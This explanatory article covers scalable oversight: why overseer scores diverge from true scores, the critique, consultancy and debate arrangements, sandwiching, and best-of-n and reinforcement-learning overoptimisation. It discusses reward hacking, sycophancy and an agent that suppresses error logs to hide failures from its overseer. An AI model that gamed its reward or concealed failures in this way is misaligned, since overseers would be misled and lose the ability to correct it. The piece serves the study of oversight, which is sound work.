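# The Gap Between Overseer Scores and True Scores When AI Is Trained with Critiques

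## Overseers, critiques and true scores

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The rules of chess supply the reward for a chess program. No comparable rules exist for a model that summarises reports or drafts contracts, so a person or another model has to judge how good each output is. That scorer makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever the scorer mistakes for good work. One proposed remedy is to have a second model write critiques, which are arguments that an output is flawed, and to show them to the scorer before it decides. The benefit depends on the quality and honesty of the critiques, and a bad critique can make the scoring worse.

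### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. The overseer is the person, program or model that scores the policy's outputs. Researchers usually call an overseer a judge when it is a language model. In each round, the policy receives a task and writes an output. The overseer reads both and returns a score. The training algorithm uses that score as the reward and adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

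In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the outputs. They cannot read every output of a long training run, so developers usually train another model to predict people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. They sampled its verdict eight times for each solution and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so a solution with six favourable verdicts earned 0.75.

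### Two scores and the gap between them

The overseer score is how good the overseer takes an output to be. The true score is how good the output is by the standard that the developer wants training to serve, which for a mathematics problem might simply be whether the final answer is right. The score gap is the average of the first minus the average of the second, with both on the same scale:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{overseer}}] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{true}}]$$

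A positive gap means that the overseer is too generous.

The arithmetic is easiest when every output is either right or wrong and the overseer either passes it or fails it. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that the overseer passes (false acceptance), and $b$ the share of right outputs that it fails (false rejection). The overseer's average is $p(1-b) + (1-p)a$ and the true average is $p$, so

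$$G = (1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the gap is 0.06. If $a$ falls to 0.15, the two kinds of error cancel and the gap is zero, but the overseer still misjudges 12% of outputs. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of a good overseer than it looks.

The two errors also do different amounts of harm in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that a false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. Judges seem to make the more harmful error more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated scoring, reports on a weak judge that marked answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria. With the verdicts of a panel of frontier models as the standard, its false positive rate was 10.3% for medicine and 19.8% for science,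 while its false negative rate was only 6.8% for medicine and 4.4% for science.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$S_{\text{overseer}} = S_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $B$ stands for the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ for random noise. If the noise averages zero, the score gap equals the average bias. A policy can raise its reward by improving the work or by producing more of whatever the judge is biased towards, and researchers call the second reward hacking.

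The bias can be silly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models started using goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company eventually found that a reward signal it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score outputs with these words above outputs to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses that did not use the personality. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this habit, but training reinforced it because the overseer score rewarded creature words and the true score did not.

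### How an overseer goes wrong

Suppose a policy model drafts a housing bill of a hundred clauses, and a legislative aide scores it on how well it would protect tenants and encourage building. Her job has three stages, and she can fail at each.

The overseer has to read the document, but she may skim it or skip the schedules at the back. Her score will be too low if she misses a useful provision and too high if she misses a loophole. Even a diligent reader can miss a pair of badly chosen words that a landlord's lawyer will soon find. Clauses also interact, and a hundred clauses make 4,950 pairs, so checking every pair for problems takes far longer than reading each clause once.

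Next she has to predict what the bill would do. She may know too little about how landlords respond to rent rules, or she may know enough but fail to think it through. Finally, she has to weigh the predicted effects against the bill's stated goals. She may care more about new construction than about current tenants, although the goals cover both. She may also be fond of a particular drafting device and convince herself that it works.

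An assistant can do much of the first two stages for the aide. It can read the schedules and report that clause 40 lets large landlords register as small ones, or work out how many of them would. The aide then only has to check a specific claim. But if she does not much mind large landlords escaping the rules, pointing out clause 40 will not change her judgment. Critiques are therefore most promising for correcting errors of reading and prediction. Errors of weighing are much harder to correct, because the assistant would have to change the standard by which the aide judges.

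### Why a low score is safer than an inflated one

Suppose two policies both draft bills that deserve 3 out of 10, and the aide gives the first policy's bills a 3 and the second's an 8. The first policy's developer can see that its bills are poor, and will train it further or shelve it. The second policy gets a high reward for poor work, which reinforces that work, and its developer has no reason to look closer. People may then rely on it. A policy that deserved a 4 and received an 8 would draft slightly better bills than the first policy but would probably be more dangerous, because the danger comes mostly from misplaced trust.

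In 2025, OpenAI described how it had released a version of its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. Its changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The numbers behind the decision to launch were all, in effect, overseer scores. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it.

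### Four ways to oversee a policy

Oversight gets harder as policies improve, because they start to produce outputs that the overseer can't check. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, in a way that keeps working once they reach and pass human level. Most proposals use AI models to help the overseer. They assume that it is easier to verify a flaw someone has pointed out than to find one, which *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with software bugs. Four arrangements recur in the experiments, and they differ in who speaks to the overseer and how each participant is rewarded.

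In direct grading, the policy submits an output and the overseer scores it without help from any other model. This score is the policy's reward. Ordinary RLHF and RLAIF work this way.

In consultancy, the policy also argues for its own output, and nobody argues against it. The policy earns its reward by persuading the overseer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. An expert who had read a short story argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could ask the expert questions. The expert's answer was assigned at random and was wrong half the time. Human judges chose the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 84% when a second expert argued for the other answer.

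Consultancy is arguably too easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested an open version in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which the consultant picks its own answer. The judge was about as easily convinced when the consultant picked the wrong answer as when it picked the right one. Training on rewards from such a judge could reinforce the policy's existing mistakes.

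In the critique arrangement, the policy submits an output, a critic argues that it is flawed, and the overseer reads both and scores the output. The policy receives this score as its reward. A critic trained by reward typically receives more when the policy receives less. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic received $1 - r$ whenever the policy received $r$. Saunders and colleagues instead trained their critics to imitate critiques that people had written.

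In one example, a model was asked to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king and answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. A useful critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a rater who has read the critique can confirm it in seconds, while one who has not could easily miss that the setting is a game. But a critic rewarded for low scores also benefits from a spurious critique, which alleges an absent or trivial flaw, whenever the overseer believes it.

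In debate, two models argue opposite sides, the overseer picks a winner, and each model is rewarded for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this form of training in *AI safety via debate*, arguing that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The overseer only has to follow this one line of argument until neither side has anything useful to add, rather than compare all possible holidays. The shortest debate is one proposal followed by one critique, so the critique arrangement with a rewarded critic is a debate in which the policy gets no reply.

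Irving and colleagues also describe what each added speaker contributes in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve or check. They replace the human judge with a checking procedure $H$ that returns yes or no. An unaided $H$ has to answer the question $q$ itself. If a model supplies an answer $x$ and $H$ only checks it, as in direct grading, the procedure can settle any question of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$: there is some answer that passes the check. One critique $y$ turns this into

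$$\exists x\,\forall y.\;H(q,x,y).$$

The policy now needs an output that $H$ accepts whatever the critic says, so a single sound critique is enough to make $H$ reject a bad output. Each further turn adds another quantifier and lets debate resolve harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that $H$ always checks correctly, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. With a fallible $H$, the "for all $y$" condition can also lead to the rejection of a correct output, because a strong enough critic will find a spurious critique that fools the overseer if even one exists.

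### Sandwiching

Measuring a score gap requires the true score, which nobody can supply for the tasks that most need scalable oversight. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task that a stronger overseer can check, but keeping that overseer out of the training. A weaker overseer gives the reward, and the stronger one measures afterwards how well the training went. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design in 2022. The name refers to the model's abilities, which lie between those of the weaker and stronger overseers.

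Their example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A group of people with no medical training tries to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They keep adjusting the model, and clinicians examine the result only after the group is satisfied with it. If the clinicians find problems, the researchers revise the oversight method and the group starts again. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because in real use no clinicians will check the result.

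Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with no training and with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants from the exam-question analysis because that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others, and was too able to stand in for a non-expert.

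Later experiments often replace the non-experts with a weak model, which is cheaper and faster. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the judge could solve only about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was then grading a stronger one. An answer key was used to measure how often the policy was right, but it did not affect the reward. Other experiments use a stronger model or a flawless program as the reference overseer for this check.

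The result is hard to generalise because nobody needs a weak overseer for a task with an answer key. Success on such tasks carries over to housing bills only if the overseer fails in similar ways on both and the help corrects those failures in similar ways. A critic that points to the right line might help both a judge that cannot follow a step of algebra and an aide who skips the schedules. But an aide's error in weighing tenants' interests has no obvious counterpart in a mathematics problem with one correct answer.

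## Why harder optimisation widens the gap

Training rewards overrated outputs along with good ones, so the gap tends to widen as a developer optimises harder for the overseer score. Whether the true score also keeps rising depends on what kind of mistakes the overseer makes about the outputs it scores highest.

### Keeping the best of n outputs

The simplest way to optimise for an overseer score is best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. A developer draws $n$ outputs from the policy, has the overseer score each one, and keeps the output with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure.

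Suppose that an output's true score $S$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the overseer's score is $U = S + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $S$ and has the same distribution. On a randomly chosen output this overseer is right on average, so the gap is zero. The sum $U$ has variance 2. If $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning output has an average overseer score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Since $S$ and $\varepsilon$ enter the sum in exactly the same way, each accounts on average for half of any given overseer score:

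$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The winner's true score is therefore half of its overseer score.

| Outputs drawn ($n$) | Overseer average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The gap grows from 0 to about 1.77 even though the overseer has not become any worse, because selection has favoured outputs that the overseer happened to overrate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

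The true average also rises throughout, so the selection is still worthwhile. An overseer that knew how noisy it was could close the gap by halving every score, but the same outputs would be selected, so the true average would not change. Noise lowers the true average at $n = 100$ to 1.77, from the 2.51 that a perfect overseer would reach.

More noise reduces how much selection raises the true score, but selection still raises it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal true scores $S$ and independent normal errors $\varepsilon$: the true score's share of any rise in overseer score is $\mathrm{Var}(S)/(\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon))$. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, the average true score at $n = 100$ is only 0.79, but it still increases with every extra draw.

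### When the true score falls

Now suppose that 1% of outputs contain something that always wins the overseer's top mark, perhaps a confident claim to have checked every step. These outputs have a true score of 0, the same as an average output. The other 99% behave as before. The developer gets an ordinary winner only if none of the $n$ outputs has the trick in it, which happens with probability $0.99^n$, so the true average is

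$$0.99^n \times \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This average is 0.70 at $n = 4$ and 1.06 at $n = 16$. It peaks at about 1.08, at roughly 23 draws, then falls to 0.65 at $n = 100$ and 0.01 at $n = 500$, which is about what the developer would get by picking an output at random.

The fall comes from the assumption that outputs with the top mark are no better than average. With independent normal noise, a higher overseer score always means a higher expected true score. With the trick, that holds only up to the top mark, where the expected true score drops to zero. The tricky outputs do damage by displacing outputs that are well above average, even though they are not bad themselves.

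The size of the errors matters less than where they fall. The 2026 paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an overseer that adds the same constant to every true score ranks outputs exactly as the true score does, so selection cannot lower the true score. That overseer is safe to optimise against even if its gap is large. The overseer in the 1% example makes its serious mistake on one output in a hundred. A developer who checked 100 random outputs would have a 37% chance of never seeing it, but checking the outputs with the highest overseer scores would reveal it much sooner.

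*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even when the overseer's errors are independent of the true score, the effect of harder optimisation depends on how rare extreme errors are. If the errors are thin-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, as in a normal distribution, selecting for an ever higher overseer score raises the true score without limit, provided that true scores have no upper bound. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true score, an extreme overseer score almost always results from an extreme error, and the expected true score falls back to the starting average.

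They also measured the scores from two open reward models, which are language models trained to predict people's ratings. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the true score. The 1% example shows how much can go wrong when errors depend on the true score, even if the overseer never gives more than 10 out of 10.

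Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, the average true score either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as $n$ grows. It can rise steadily, fall from the first extra draw, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They deliberately produced a rise and fall using 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The overseer's score matched the true score except among the responses the overseer scored highest, where they reversed the relationship. As $n$ grew, the average true score climbed at first and then collapsed.

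### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The number of draws measures optimisation pressure for best-of-n but is no use for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. Researchers therefore often use KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

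It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that $\pi_0$ rarely produced.

Best-of-n has a convenient formula. Replace each output's overseer score with its rank $u$, running from 0 for the lowest-scoring output that the policy might produce to 1 for the highest. The rank of a single draw is uniform, and the rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

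$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats at $n = 4$, 1.84 at $n = 16$ and 3.62 at $n = 100$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. It is accurate when every output is so rare that the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. For a policy that can only answer 0 or 1, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many draws the developer takes. Long texts are usually much closer to the case where duplicates are unlikely.

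In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to trace the rise and fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so their reference overseer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they counted as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of outputs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

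With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gain in true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the overseer. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and $b$ how strongly the overseer's errors later pull it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n curve more strictly than most fitted curves are tested. They chose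 its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with a new experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The example with normal noise also fits the best-of-n curve, but with $b = 0$. Its true average is between 0.91 and 0.93 times $d$ at all three values of $n$ above 1 in the table. Such noise can't make the true average fall, so Gao and colleagues looked for another cause. They suspect outputs unlike any that the overseer learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the overseer's training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it.

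Larger overseers had a smaller $b$. More training data also helped, although overseers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true score than one with 1.2 billion, but their true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and they had nearly the same gap.

Those policies were far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues did not think the policies could deliberately manipulate an overseer, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. The curves may also look different when the reward comes from a language-model judge, as it often does today. Because a reward model defined the true score, the experiment does not measure any difference between what human raters choose and what they want.

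### How much gain the rating data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of rating data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If the overseer learns from $M$ comparisons, in each of which a rater picks the better of two outputs, and the policy has a KL budget $K$, which limits its divergence from the starting policy, then the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$.

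Their model is a selection problem much like the noise example. There is a large pool of possible outputs, whose true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy picks among the suitable outputs without knowing anything about their true scores, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons. Whatever method it uses, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

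$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the gain, for any positive $t$. Under the starting policy the gain is normal with mean 0, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and therefore

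$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ outputs. The comparisons give no information about any other output, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared outputs suit a particular prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would exceed the mean by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$, the expected gain from taking the largest of about $2pM$ normal draws.

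A policy's gain can come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of this upper bound when both the data and the budget are large. If raters compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs, they produce a complete ranking, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked output that suits the prompt. Noisy comparisons lead to the same result, but averaging out the errors takes more of them.

Aouad and colleagues then ran an updated version of the 2022 experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the overseers were models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each overseer, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true average it reached. With the smallest overseer, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for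 $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ to distinguish the two forms using that overseer's results. For the two larger overseers, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better than $\ln M$ when the comparisons were free of noise. With noisy comparisons, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was around 95% to 96%.

This is good evidence that returns to rating data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from variety rather than the number of comparisons. They also used the true scores to find each peak, so the fits test the peak's height but not whether the theory correctly predicts where it occurs.

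### When to stop

According to the theory, the KL budget should grow as $\ln(pM)$. With a smaller budget the policy misses some of the achievable gain, and with a larger one it may optimise for the overseer's errors. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to $\ln n - 1$ for large $n$, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can use roughly twice as many draws. Even a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40% if every output suits every prompt. Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so the rule shows how the budget should grow with the data but not where it should start.

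In reinforcement learning, developers usually limit the KL divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the overseer score without measurably raising the true score, so it widened the gap. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

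A KL budget does not carry over from one optimisation method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true score. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while others do a lot of harm with very little divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average overseer score while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true score stays near the starting level. The policy produces an output with an enormous overseer score $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, this probability falls, and because such outputs were not especially rare under the starting policy, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. An upper limit on the overseer's score rules out this failure.

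In practice, too, the gap can widen while the measured divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the overseer score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01, though the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger if the log gives an average per token, as is common. The 84 questions are a small sample, but by the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

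The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to collect some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues' method takes a sample of outputs with both overseer and true scores and calculates the $n$ at which the average true score peaks. The true scores have to be collected only once, but the sample must include enough outputs that the overseer rates highest. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer form of selection that sometimes passes over the top-scoring output. When the overseer misranked only the top 5% of outputs, this softer selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards.

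Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once $n$ passes a critical value. They also design a selection rule that limits how strongly the policy can favour any output that was initially rare. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy under their rule levelled off. The developer still has to decide how strict the limit should be.

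Another option is to continue optimising but retrain the overseer on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new overseer for each, would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the true score. They did not test this, and the estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages. Retraining would also not reduce ordinary noise, which affects $a$.

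*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of a very capable system that fully optimises a fixed score based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is harmless, but full optimisation is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true score. A system limited to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The argument assumes that almost all outcomes are close to worthless, so an optimiser with a poorly informed objective is likely to land on a bad one. That assumption seems more reasonable for an AI system that controls a power grid than for one that summarises reports.

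### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The tricky outputs in the 1% example were an assumption. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how such outputs arise when an overseer sees only part of what the policy did. For instance, a person who reviews an AI agent's work may read a log of its commands without inspecting the computer.

Let $s$ be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, $G(s)$ its true score and $O(s)$ the part that the overseer sees. The overseer forms a belief $B$ about what might have happened and gives the attempt the true score that it expects under that belief:

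$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$. The score gap is the average of $E^+$ minus the average of $E^-$. This overseer has clear goals and weighs the possibilities sensibly. Its only handicap is its limited view, like that of a competent aide who has not seen the schedules of the housing bill.

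In the paper's main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5. It leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the overseer thinks the two are equally likely, it scores that log −2.

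An agent that tries the installation and logs honestly averages 3.5 on both the overseer score and the true score. An agent that suppresses errors averages a true score of 3 but an overseer score of 4.5, a gap of 1.5, because the overseer gives each hidden failure −2 instead of −5. Training on the overseer score therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. Honest logging earns the higher overseer score only if the overseer is more than five-sixths sure that a log with suppressed errors conceals a failure.

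However, a suspicious overseer can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent would do best to stop after the drivers. An overseer that is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure gives stopping a score of −4.4. Trying the installation with honest logging scores −2.5, so training teaches the agent to try it just to avoid suspicion. The gap between the overseer score and the true score is then zero, but the true score is 3.5 lower than if the agent had stopped.

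Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher overseer score and a higher average overestimation error. In overjustification, it has a lower true score and a lower average underestimation error, because it sacrifices real value to make its work look as good as it is. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

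They prove that whenever the policy with the highest overseer score is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not also have the highest overseer score, at least one of these failures must occur. The reasoning is short. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ for a policy's average overseer score and true score, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for its average errors. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

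The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. Either its overestimation error $\bar{E}^+$ is higher (deceptive inflation) or its underestimation error $\bar{E}^-$ is lower (overjustification). The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that training finds the policy with the highest overseer score, though a real training run may stop well short of that policy.

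One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the overseer could not see. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in four small simulations, and this correction led to the right one in three of them. The one failure was in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the overseer's feedback could not show how much the overseer disliked the suppression. The correction also requires an exact description of the overseer's beliefs, which developers are unlikely to have. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the overseer question the policy about what happened, or adding some more expensive evaluations in which the overseer sees everything.

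## Choosing a task and measures that reveal the gap

To test whether critiques narrow the score gap, researchers need a task with known true scores, even though critiques matter most where the true scores are unknown. The task determines which overseer errors the experiment can detect. The measure matters too, because a judge that does no better than chance can still have an average gap of zero.

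### Four kinds of test task

Synthetic games give researchers the most control. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy is given six good words and four bad ones and produces a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hits a bad one, and the true score is the number of good words it guessed. The overseer is another program, which estimates this score by querying the guesser about which of two words is closer to the clue. If it makes every comparison, it gets the true score exactly. Researchers can then build in a flaw, for instance by making the overseer ignore two of the four bad words. They can also generate as many games as they need. The paper's final runs used roughly 100 times as much data as its first attempts.

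The drawback is that the overseer has only the flaws the researchers thought of. In this game, each oversight method either corrected a flaw completely or did nothing about it, and the code determined which before training began. Confident prose also has no effect on an overseer that only compares words. A game is useful for studying how training responds to a known flaw, but not for finding out which flaws real judges have.

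Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases allow the judge to be a real language model, with whatever weaknesses it has, because a script can check thousands of outputs with little compute. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of an error such a script catches. In a problem where three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, a policy in training got every step right until the total, which it gave as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer.

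These tasks do not test for errors of weighing. The judge may also be able to solve the problem without help, which someone reviewing a hundred clauses can rarely do. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no answer is objectively correct, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

Another way to put the judge at a disadvantage is to hide information from it. In the story experiments that introduced consultancy, the experts had read the story and the judge had not. This design works even with a highly capable judge and allows questions that call for interpretation rather than calculation. But a critic can help the judge just by quoting the text. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, and Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and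 Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, add that an unaided judge is a weak baseline here, because it has seen less of the story than a judge who has heard a debate about it.

Open-ended writing has no answer key. The usual solution, which Gao and colleagues used in 2022, is to use a large reward model as the reference model, whose score counts as the true score. Labelling then takes only computing time, and almost any prompt will do. However, the experiment can't detect errors that the overseer and the reference model share, and Gao and colleagues noted that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. It also can't detect mistakes by the people whose ratings trained the reference model. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reference model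 trained on those ratings would presumably have given the hand a high score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how badly this can go wrong. Their reference, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and in some cases its reasoning too, then trained policies against these judges. One policy, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, earned very high scores from both its judge and the reference, so the training looked successful from the scores alone.

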